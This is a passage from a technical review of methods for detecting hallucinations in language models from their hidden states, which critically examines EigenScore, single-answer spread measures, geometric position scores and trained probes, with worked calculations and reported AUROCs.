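The score depends heavily on how many different wordings the samples contain. A hidden state depends only on the text the model has processed so far, so if two answers are worded identically, their hidden states are identical and the second adds no new direction. In Chen and colleagues' worked examples, the number of eigenvalues above the 0.001 floor equals the number of distinct wordings. When they asked LLaMA-7B from which country the United States won its independence, the sampled answers were "britain", "england" or "great britain", and three eigenvalues exceeded the floor. Semantic entropy is designed to group answers with the same meaning, whereas EigenScore gives each new wording its own direction. Similar wordings raise the score less.

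The EigenScore can therefore miss an error that the model repeats. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the model named the Detroit Red Wings in every sample, though the right answer was the Montreal Canadiens. When asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, it correctly answered "electors" every time. Both batches have one large eigenvalue and nine at the floor, so both score −2.63 (the worked examples use base-10 logarithms), and no threshold can separate them.

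Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such cases by clipping extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer, which they thought made it overconfident. They cap each coordinate at the thresholds for the top and bottom 0.2% of recently recorded values. EigenScore uses an earlier layer, the middle one, so clipping can affect the score only by changing the words the model generates. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that it rarely makes the model vary its answers when it would otherwise repeat the same error.

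### How well EigenScore holds up

With LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues' measure of hidden-state spread reached an AUROC of 0.808 on CoQA and 0.812 on SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage of text. It reached 0.771 on Natural Questions and 0.829 on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory. A much simpler measure, the average word overlap between samples, reached 0.778, 0.764, 0.759 and 0.840 on the same four datasets. For this model, using the hidden states improved AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 when it had a passage and made almost no difference when it had to recall facts.

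Ricco and colleagues reran EigenScore in 2026 on CoQA-89K. They used two Llama 2 models in place of the original LLaMA models, whose files were no longer on Hugging Face. The mean AUROC was 77.0%, compared with the 79.7% they quote from the original study. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 2.6 points lower than the LLaMA model it replaced, the 13-billion-parameter one scored 3.0 points higher, and OPT-6.7B scored 8.5 points lower than in the original study. With only 199 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points, so only the drop for OPT-6.7B is hard to attribute to chance.

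The rerun broadly supports the original figure, but it may not test hidden states. Ricco and colleagues don't say whether they used hidden states here or sentence embeddings, which they used on SOCRATES-300K.

Both studies also relied on ROUGE-L labels, and this matters more than the choice of model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored several detectors on three question sets, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from a language model judge. Human raters agreed with the judge far more than with ROUGE-L, although the sample they rated deliberately included many answers on which the two sets of labels disagreed.

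| Model and detector | Mean AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | Mean AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral-7B, EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore outperforms semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels but does worse on both with the judge's labels. Answer format probably explains part of this. A model that phrases its answers in many ways gets a high EigenScore, and ROUGE-L tends to count its wordier answers as wrong. When *The Illusion of Progress* added five examples of the expected format to the prompt, EigenScore's AUROC with the judge's labels rose to 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral. Scores based only on answer length often did as well as the more elaborate detectors.

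Later versions of EigenScore also differ from the original. Chen and colleagues found that the middle layer worked clearly better than the last one, and the last token better than an average over tokens. But the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) averages over tokens in the last layer by default, and a related consistency score in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also uses the last layer. A weak result from either would therefore be poor evidence against the original design.

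### Spread within a single answer

EigenScore needs several answers and gives them a single score, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) propose measures that need only one answer. They point out that models often repeat the same error, which undermines any comparison between samples. They also note that a model that gives a false answer will often give the true one in another sample, and infer from this that a false statement should leave some trace in the hidden states of a model that processes it.

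The method runs the question and the answer through the model once and records the hidden state of every token. If the model that wrote the answer isn't accessible, an open model can process the text instead. Sriramanan and colleagues report that the method is up to 45 and 450 times faster than other detectors because it generates no extra samples.

Their hidden score is

HS = (1/m) log det(HHᵀ) = (1/m) Σᵢ log λᵢ

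where H has one row for each of the m tokens, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. This looks like EigenScore, but the rows are the tokens of one text and not the final tokens of several. A high value means that the token vectors span a large volume, which Sriramanan and colleagues associate with hallucination.

Volume depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angles between them. For two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, the determinant is 1 and the score is 0. At 30 degrees, the determinant falls to 0.25 and the score to −0.69. Doubling the length of both vectors then raises the score by 1.39, which more than makes up for the narrower angle.

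The attention score uses the weights with which each token draws on the text so far. In each layer, several attention heads compute such weights separately, and in each head a token's weights on itself and on all earlier tokens add up to 1. If aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j on itself in head i, the score for a layer with n heads is

AS = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ log aᵢⱼ

A high value means that tokens draw mostly on themselves and little on the preceding text.

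Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, added matrix entropy, which other researchers had used to study how much information hidden states contain. It turns the eigenvalues of HHᵀ into shares of their total, qᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ, and computes

ME = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

Shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and three equal shares give 1.10. A high value means the token vectors spread evenly over many directions. Unlike the hidden score, matrix entropy does not change when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a related measure, effective rank, to estimate how many distinct meanings a set of vectors represents. Effective rank is e raised to the power of a similar entropy, so three equal shares count as three meanings.

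Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with high attention scores, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weak self-attention as the possible warning sign. The latter uses labelled examples to choose the best layer and threshold, so these measures can require labels even without a trained classifier.

The measures from *LLM-Check* have done poorly in independent tests on answers that models wrote themselves. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the hidden score predicted the judge's labels barely better than guessing, with a mean AUROC of 0.520 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.544 for Mistral-7B. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) tested the attention score with Llama-3.1-8B on six question sets and found AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.67.

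### What the measures respond to

To find out what these measures detect, Yeats and colleagues wrote answers that each had only one kind of fault. They started with 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 questions about the year of a historical event, and 80 about how often a word occurs in a list. Every correct answer follows the same template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

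They then altered these answers in five ways, each at three levels of severity:

- They changed the number, by up to 999 for multiplications, 50 for years and 3 for counts.
- They inserted "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the number.
- They put the answer after a different question.
- They repeated the answer up to four times, with conflicting numbers.
- They cut the answer off before the end.

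Llama-3.1-8B processed each text, and Yeats and colleagues computed the measures in every layer. These are the AUROCs for the most severe level, using the best layer in each case:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
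| Wrong number, all questions mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Not" inserted, mixed | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question, mixed | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting repetitions, mixed | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut off, mixed | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three measures detect irrelevant answers much better than wrong ones, except on multiplication questions. The row for "not" is hard to interpret because Yeats and colleagues classify it as low confidence, but "the answer is not 2438" denies the right answer rather than expressing doubt about it.

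An AUROC of 0.03 means that nearly every incoherent answer had a lower hidden score than nearly every correct one, so the score separated the two well but in the wrong direction. A detector could flag low scores instead of high ones, but it would then miss wrong numbers, which tend to raise the score.

Yeats and colleagues conclude that matrix entropy responds to incoherence, while the other two measures respond to irrelevant and incomplete answers. Length could explain much of this pattern. Their incoherent answers are several times longer than the correct ones, and their incomplete answers are shorter. Each measure shifts in one direction for the longer answers and in the opposite direction for the shorter ones. The reversal is almost perfect for multiplication, where the hidden score has an AUROC of 0.00 for incoherent answers and 0.99 for incomplete ones, and matrix entropy has 0.99 and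 0.00.

Repetition would have this effect even without contradiction. Near-identical sentences produce near-identical vectors, which lead to tiny eigenvalues. These lower the hidden score, which averages the eigenvalues' logarithms. Isolating the effect of incoherence would require comparing four conflicting statements with four that agree.

Another problem is that the wrong numbers came from the researchers rather than the model. Yeats and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the model computes its hidden states from the text regardless of who wrote it. That is correct for any given text, but a model's own errors are answers it gave enough probability to generate, and it would rarely answer 46 × 53 with a number that is off by 500. The measures may therefore detect surprising text more than false text. This would help explain why larger errors were easier to detect, and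 why the hidden score did so badly on answers that models wrote themselves.

### When topics mix

For the largest numerical errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.92 on multiplications alone and 0.57 when Yeats and colleagues mixed the three topics in roughly equal numbers. Part of this drop occurs because multiplication is the easiest of the three topics, which average 0.71 when scored separately.

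The rest comes from differences between the topics themselves. Each topic has its own typical score, and the gaps between topics are much larger than the gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose that the topics' scores didn't overlap at all. About a third of the pairs would compare answers on the same topic, and the measure would rank those as well as before. In the other two thirds, topic alone would decide the order, and half of these pairs would come out right by chance. The expected AUROC is

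0.71 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.57

which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, close to the reported 0.56 and 0.60. It is only approximate, because the best layer differs between topics. Still, it suggests that a raw score from a mixed set of questions mainly identifies the topic.

Yeats and colleagues supplied wrong answers in the same way for every topic, so recognising the topic couldn't improve the scores here. In ordinary use, some topics produce more errors than others. A score that varies by topic would then seem to detect errors if the error-prone topics happened to score high, and would do worse than guessing if they scored low.

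### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Yeats and colleagues reduce the effect of topic by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself, a method they call perturbation normalisation. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, run all six altered texts through the model, and compute

f* = (f − μ)/s

where f is the original answer's score on any of the three measures, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. A correct answer should score lower than its neighbours, and a wrong one should not.

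Suppose a correct multiplication scores 4.4 and its altered versions average 5.0, while a correct date scores 8.4 and its altered versions average 9.0. If each set of altered versions has a standard deviation of 0.2, both correct answers have an f* of −3, and the large difference between the topics disappears.

On the mixed questions, using the smallest errors, normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The normalised scores are much better evidence of a link to correctness than the raw scores. The original and its altered versions have the same topic and almost the same wording, so neither topic nor incoherence can explain the difference.

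However, the test is easier than it looks, because adding one of the six numbers to a slightly wrong answer often restores the right one. For counting questions it always does, because the smallest errors are off by exactly one. If the errors were spread evenly over their ranges, the right answer would be among the altered versions for about two thirds of the wrong answers in the mixed set. In those cases, the method compares the wrong answer directly with the right one. Yeats and colleagues report that the normalised hidden score also separates larger errors well, but they give AUROCs only for the smallest ones.

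Most answers also lack the obvious neighbours that numbers have. For the Nobel Peace Prize, someone would have to list plausible rival laureates. Normalisation needs no training, unlike the probes that Yeats and colleagues use to catch faulty tool calls, but it does need a suitable set of alternatives for every question and an extra run of the model for each alternative. With such a list, one could check which answer the model assigns the highest probability, a baseline that Yeats and colleagues do not include.

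The experiment also does not separate true answers from answers to which the model assigns high probability. The two coincide when the model answers correctly, and Yeats and colleagues do not report separate results for the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, the model's false answer might well stand out from its neighbours just as a true one does.

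## Where a hidden state lies and how it moves through the layers

Comparing sampled answers fails when a model repeats the same error. If the hidden states of false answers lay in different places from those of true ones, or took different paths through the layers, a detector could work from a single answer, or even from the question alone.

### Distance from what the model has memorised

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose that each fact a model has learned creates an attractor basin, a region of hidden-state space that draws in nearby states. Differently worded questions about one fact should therefore lead to nearly the same state, just as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. On this account, a model hallucinates about an unknown fact because no basin exists for it. The output layer still turns the resulting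 state into probabilities, which can favour one token as strongly as they would for a known fact.

Testing this requires knowing exactly what a model has learned. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to recall a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented entities. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. They then asked the model for the codes of these entities and of others it had never seen.

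Liang and colleagues detect hallucination using the geometric margin, the distance from the hidden state to the nearest memorised basin. They report that it catches every hallucination without rejecting any correct answer. A detector based on the entropy of the output probabilities would have to reject most correct answers. With one type of adapter, the entropy for unseen entities was only 0.17 bits, although more than 1,000 tokens ranked above the correct one.

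This result depends on conditions that ordinary use lacks. Calculating the margin requires knowing where the basins are, and nobody has a list of the facts a model absorbed in pretraining. In this task, the model also learned a code for every entity it had seen, so the margin may only show that an identifier is familiar. Real models often see a person's name without learning the person's birthday. Training the model on some entities without giving their codes would separate familiarity from knowledge.

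The adapter also created the errors by causing the model to invent codes for unseen entities. Without the adapter, the model correctly declined to give any. A misconception that a model has memorised should have a basin too, so its margin would be as small as a true fact's.

Some of Liang and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the idea that hallucination means the absence of a basin. They traced the hidden states for 60 questions about unseen entities, and 31 ended in the basin of a memorised entity. The invented codes also matched memorised codes 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict. If chance means a random draw from the 90,000 possible codes, of which 1,586 were memorised, then 1.8% of the invented codes should have matched and roughly a third did. Many of these errors look like recall of the wrong fact, but only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the entity with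 the nearest hidden state. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the output layer.

The study also examined errors about facts the model did know. After training on 53 phrasings of the question, the model recalled the codes regardless of phrasing, but its accuracy at reading a code from the prompt fell to 0%. When the prompt contradicted the memorised code, the model gave the memorised first digit about 77% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit. The output entropy stayed flat throughout, so it did not indicate the conflict.

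Liang and colleagues expect confident hallucinations to become more common as models grow. They propose that the share of hallucinations with maximal confidence is

C = exp(−c/Δ)

where c is a constant and Δ is the average gap between the scores of the candidate tokens, which grows with the cube root of the model's scale. If c/Δ is 1, the share is 37%. A model eight times larger would have twice the gap, and the share would rise to 61%. Small models would then be the easiest place to catch hallucinations from output probabilities, and a detector that worked well on them might fail on larger ones.

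### Whether false answers have regions of their own

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) proposes that hallucinations have basins too, which it describes as regions where a model's output no longer depends on the context it received. Pushing the hidden states of factual answers towards such a region made hallucination more likely. This shows that a state's position affects the answer, but it is weaker evidence for a basin. Moving a state towards the states that precede false answers could have the same effect even if the region did not attract states. If the region were a basin, states would also return to it after a small push away.

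*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and false answers that start from the same hidden state and diverge when the model samples its first token. Corrupting a run at a single step trapped it in the false answer in 87.5% of cases. The paper concludes that the basin for false answers is stable and easy to enter. But a sampled token stays in the text, so the words already written could keep the model on the false answer even without a basin, as in the Nobel example.

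These accounts may describe different errors. Liang and colleagues asked about facts the model had never learned, while *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* starts from prompts that can lead to either a correct or a false answer. A missing fact might have no region of its own, while unstable recall might involve two competing regions.

### Distance from answerable questions

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, looks for trouble before the model writes anything. The method compares a new question with a set of questions known to have answers. It averages the last-layer hidden states of all the question's tokens to get a vector x, and computes

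d = 1 − cos(x − m, c)

where m is the average vector of all questions in the experiment, and c is the average of x − m over the answerable ones. A distance of 0 means that the question points in the same direction as the typical answerable question, and 1 means that it is perpendicular to it.

Du wrote pairs of questions that differ in one element, such as "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?", which has an answer, and "What is the last Fibonacci number?", which doesn't. The code questions are about what a line of Python returns, and the factual pairs include questions about the currencies of Japan and Atlantis. The table gives the range over three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The last column shows how often randomly shuffling the labels produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

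| Questions | Pairs | Distance, answerable | Distance, unanswerable | AUROC | Shuffled gap as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.65–0.68 | 1.04–1.06 | 0.78–0.84 | under 0.01% |
| Code | 30 | 0.82–0.89 | 1.17–1.23 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.8–15.5% |
| Facts | 10 | 0.30–0.33 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.66–0.71 | 36–57% |

The AUROCs are too high, because Du scores the same answerable questions that define the centre. For example, if ten vectors of equal length are all perpendicular to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with their average, so its distance is 0.68. An eleventh vector perpendicular to all ten has a distance of 1. The measure would perfectly separate the ten from any such vector, although the only difference is that the ten were used to define the centre.

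The shuffling test accounts for this because Du recomputes the centre after each shuffle. The result for mathematics passes the test easily. For factual questions, shuffled labels did as well as the real ones about half the time, so an AUROC of around 0.7 is no evidence of a signal. Du argues that the sample was large enough, since ten pairs revealed the effect in mathematics. That makes an equally large effect for facts unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

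Even in mathematics, the distance may reflect wording. One question asks for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, which sounds more like a factual question than a sum. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable questions lay closer to the factual centre than to the mathematical one. Yeats and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to topic in measures of spread. The gap between answerable and unanswerable questions was largest in layers 2 to 5 and fell by more than half by the last layer, which would fit the models reacting to unusual phrasing. Du acknowledges this possibility and suggests controlling for how predictable the text is.

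A large distance also does not mean that the model will hallucinate. The same two questions had the largest distances in both Qwen and Llama, but Qwen recognised them as undefined while Llama gave false answers. The distance is still useful when a model repeats the same answer. Du also measured how often five sampled answers to each question disagreed, but this reached an AUROC of only 0.30 to 0.62 in mathematics because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

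### Comparing a state with the output weights

Image classifiers have a related problem. One trained to recognise cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as a cat or a dog. Researchers have developed many scores to detect such out-of-distribution inputs, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of them to language models. The paper starts from the fact that a language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary.

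The output layer holds a weight vector wᵥ for each token v. The token's score is the dot product of wᵥ with the final hidden state z, plus a constant that many models omit. The NCI score measures how closely the state points towards the weight vector of the top-scoring token:

NCI = ‖w‖ · cos(w, z − μ)

Here w is the top token's weight vector, and μ is the average hidden state during training. Nobody can compute that average for a typical model, so Liu and colleagues substitute the point where all tokens' scores are most nearly equal. In a model without added constants, that point is the origin, and the formula reduces to the top token's score divided by the length of z.

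The fDBD score measures how far the state would have to move before another token c overtook the top one. This distance is approximately

D = (score of top token − score of c) / ‖w − w_c‖

If the two scores are 12 and 9 and the weight vectors lie 1.5 apart, the distance is 2. fDBD divides each distance by the length of z − μ and averages the results over the alternative tokens. The final score for both NCI and fDBD is the average over all the tokens of the answer, and a low value suggests an error.

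Liu and colleagues compared these scores with ten other detectors that need no training, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The questions came from CSQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (algebra), and the models reasoned step by step before answering. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Best of the ten other detectors | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
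| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.771 |

fDBD beats the best alternative in all six rows, but only by 0.01 to 0.035. The best alternative differs from row to row, so a user couldn't have picked it in advance. On Qwen3-32B, fDBD beat three simpler measures of output probability by 0.04 to 0.07. Both scores add only about 2% to generation time. The detectors that compare samples used only three samples, but raising this to ten barely helped SelfCheckGPT on AQuA.

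These scores depend on the hidden state only through the output weights, so they share a weakness with output probabilities. A state that strongly favours one token lies far from every boundary, whether the token is right or wrong. If Liang and colleagues are right that the output layer can't distinguish a known fact from an unknown one, neither score will reliably detect confident errors.

### The path through the layers

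A hidden state's path might contain information that its final position lacks. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) tests this with a method called Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. GPT-2 read labelled statements instead of writing its own answers. Some statements came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Mir constructed others. One constructed statement correctly dates the French Revolution to 1789, and the false version gives 1812.

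The method works in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states of the statement's tokens at each layer.
2. Turn the same statement into a sentence embedding with a separate encoder.
3. Pass both through small trained networks that map them into a shared space, which gives a vector h_ℓ for each layer ℓ and a vector e for the embedding, all of length 1.
4. Compute the alignment h_ℓ·e, the velocity ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖, and the acceleration, which Mir defines as the cosine between two successive steps.

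Mir expected true statements to converge steadily on e and false ones to wander. These are the averages over 500 statements:

| Measure | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at the last layer | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Acceleration | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Layer of convergence | 11.7 | 3.0 |

The training was designed to produce this difference in alignment. The networks in step 3 learn from labelled statements, with a penalty of (1 − s)² for a true statement with alignment s and max(0, s + 0.2)² for a false one, which pushes the alignment of true statements towards 1 and that of false ones to −0.2 or below. Mir's "ground-truth embedding" e encodes the statement itself, whether true or false, and holds no separate record of the right answer. The layer of convergence also depends on alignment, so it isn't independent evidence either.

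Velocity and acceleration were not training targets, and they don't differ between true and false statements. So for GPT-2, the way the state moves doesn't support the original idea.

How well the trained alignment works on new statements matters for what follows. Mir reports an AUROC of 0.959 and an F1 of 0.92, but used 800 of the 1,000 statements for training. If the 500 in the table came from the same set, at least 300 of them were used for training. In describing the training, Mir gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false statements) of about 73% alongside a validation loss. This accuracy may be a better guide to performance on unseen statements.

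The comparison with other detectors has a similar problem. Mir lists AUROCs of 0.891 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.959 for the new method on TruthfulQA, but 0.959 is also the new method's score on the mixed set, so the figure probably includes the constructed pairs. SelfCheckGPT also was not trained on the labels. A fairer test would train an ordinary classifier on sentence embeddings of the same 800 statements, to see whether using GPT-2's layers improves detection.

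### Three proposed types of hallucination

The token table, with its one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, offers yet another kind of position. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted the whole-word tokens of 11 models into 40 clusters each and proposed three types of hallucination:

- In center-drift, the prompt gives little guidance, and the model falls back on common, generic words near the middle of the table.
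- In wrong-well convergence, the model settles on a cluster that is coherent but wrong for the context.
- In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training, and the model's words fit no cluster well.

Korun found real clusters in all 11 models, but nine of the models, including BERT, are not designed to generate text. Korun also notes that the measurements describe the structure of the embeddings, not the truth of a statement.

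A follow-up, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), tested whether the three types leave different traces. Korun had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 15 prompts of each type for 60 tokens, and repeated this 20 times with new random draws. The center-drift prompts were fragments like "It is", the wrong-well prompts contained ambiguous words like "bank", and the coverage-gap prompts combined obscure technical terms.

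Only the coverage-gap prompts stood out, and they differed in vector length rather than direction. In the token table, the vectors for the words that followed these prompts had an average length of 3.22, compared with 3.11 for each of the other types. The difference was significant against wrong-well prompts in 18 of the 20 runs and against center-drift prompts in 13. In the last-layer hidden states, coverage-gap prompts instead had the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the difference from center-drift was significant in only four. Center-drift and wrong-well prompts were indistinguishable on every measure in nearly every run.

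Vocabulary probably explains the result in the token table. A prompt about "categorified quantum groups" is likely to produce rare technical words, and rare words have longer vectors in GPT-2's table. Counting rare words might work just as well. Korun also didn't check whether the continuations were false. For example, GPT-2 continued "The bank announced record levels of" with "deposits", which is an ordinary way to complete an ambiguous prompt.

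### Counting tokens as independent evidence

Korun's most useful finding is that the 15 × 60 = 900 tokens produced for each type of prompt are not 900 independent observations. Tokens in the same continuation share a topic and a style, so each one adds less information than a token from a new prompt. Treating them as independent is an error known as pseudoreplication.

Its cost can be estimated. If each prompt yields m tokens, and the measurements of two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n tokens are worth only

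n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, Korun's 900 tokens would be worth 900/6.9, or about 130. The true standard error would be √6.9 = 2.6 times as large as the test assumes. A difference that seems to be three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.003, would really be 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.25. If there were no difference at all, the test would still report a significant one in about 46% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

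Korun observed inflation of this kind in GPT-2's hidden states. On one measure, a state's similarity to the nearest cluster centre, wrong-well and coverage-gap prompts differed significantly in 80% of runs when Korun counted every token. When Korun averaged the tokens of each prompt, they differed significantly in 5% of runs, the rate expected by chance. This is a 16-fold inflation, and the other comparisons were inflated at least four-fold. Korun describes this as inflating effects, but the ratios compare how often a test was significant, not how large the difference was.

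A related limitation is that all 20 runs use the same 45 prompts. The runs show that the result doesn't depend on chance in a single round of sampling, but new prompts might give a different result. The same limitation applies to any study that samples many answers to a few questions.

### Results on factual questions

Most of the positive results for position come from invented codes, impossible sums and reasoning problems, and there is much less evidence from ordinary factual questions. Liang and colleagues report that the margin also separates correct answers from hallucinations on natural-language factual questions, without any adapter. If this holds more widely, it would be the strongest result for a position measure. Applying the margin to a new subject would presumably still require locating the basins with a set of facts that someone has confirmed the model knows.

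The scores based on output weights have a smaller but more practical advantage. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.682 for NCI and 0.678 for fDBD, compared with 0.638 for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions. A 7-billion-parameter model graded the answers, and it may reproduce some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Liu and colleagues also warn that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Averaging over a whole chain of reasoning can smooth out noise, but a one-word answer has few tokens to average. This is a serious restriction because factual questions typically have short answers.

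*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes another reason single-fact errors are hard to detect, based on sentence embeddings. Its dataset contains false answers from people who didn't know the right one. In technical subjects, they often gave an answer in the usual form but with the wrong details. The embedding mostly reflected the form, and the wrong details had little effect on it. Hidden states may not behave the same way, but averaging them over a whole question or answer could similarly dilute the effect of a wrong name or date.

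The FalseCite dataset, from *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, pairs false claims with misleading or fabricated citations. The citations made GPT-4o mini, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B hallucinate more, and the increase was largest in GPT-4o mini. The hidden states formed a similar shape whether or not the model hallucinated. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o mini's internals, so this observation must rest on the two smaller models. It counts against detectors that look for a distinctive overall shape, but a detector could still use the position of the hidden states, because two clouds of points can have the same shape and be slightly offset along one of thousands of directions. Finding that direction takes labelled examples.

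## Training a probe to read correctness from a hidden state

A probe takes a hidden state and estimates whether the answer is correct. Measures of spread and position assume that errors look a certain way, such as scattered or far from a known region, whereas a probe learns from labelled answers whichever direction best separates right from wrong. This often makes the probe more accurate, but it can also learn anything correlated with the labels, including the topic of the question and the length of the answer.

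### The recipe

1. Have the model answer many questions, and save its hidden states.
2. Label each answer correct or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Choose a layer and a token, which together pick out one hidden state h per answer.
4. Fit a formula that turns h into a probability of correctness.
5. Test the probe on questions it has not seen, and then on a different dataset.

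The usual formula is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, b is a constant, and σ maps the score w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2 gives p = 0.88. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the total penalty over the labelled answers. The penalty is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so a score of 2 gives a penalty of 0.13 if the answer is correct and 2.13 if it is wrong.

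In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 coordinates, which is usually enough for a probe to separate 4,000 training answers even if their labels are random. So, as with the Fisher direction, only the score on new answers is meaningful. Researchers often fit a hundred or more probes, one for each combination of layer and token, and luck will inflate the best probe's score unless they choose it on a separate validation set.

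The labelled errors in step 2 are hard to do without. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses an idealised detector that sees many correct statements and can question the model at length. Labelled errors make reliable detection possible for this detector, whose task is otherwise equivalent to identifying a language from examples alone, a classic and very hard problem. The result concerns what a detector can learn eventually and does not specify how many labels to collect.

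Step 5 can go wrong if the dataset has several answers to each question. When some of them are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can memorise which answer is right, much as APORIA-LP does. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) measured the effect on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using a large probe called ACT-ViT. On TyDiQA-GP, the AUROC was 0.868 when answers to the same question could appear in both sets, and 0.828 when they could not. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.876 and 0.854.

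The same experiment also compared right and wrong answers to a single unseen question. The AUROC was 0.82 on TyDiQA-GP and 0.79 on TruthfulQA, though the TruthfulQA figure varied considerably between runs. So this probe did more than recognise hard questions. The spread of sentence embeddings, which uses no labels, could do little more than that on TriviaQA.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran true and false statements through language models and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to classify each statement as true or false. The network did better than guessing even on topics left out of training. But Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on statements containing "not".

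Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth* (which shares its title with Mir's paper), suggest a reason. Plain statements that link closely associated terms, such as "Paris is in France", tend to be true, while their negations, such as "Paris is not in France", tend to be false. A probe trained only on plain statements may therefore learn to detect association instead of truth. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities together with their negations, the probes did better on other datasets, mostly because they classified other negated statements more accurately.

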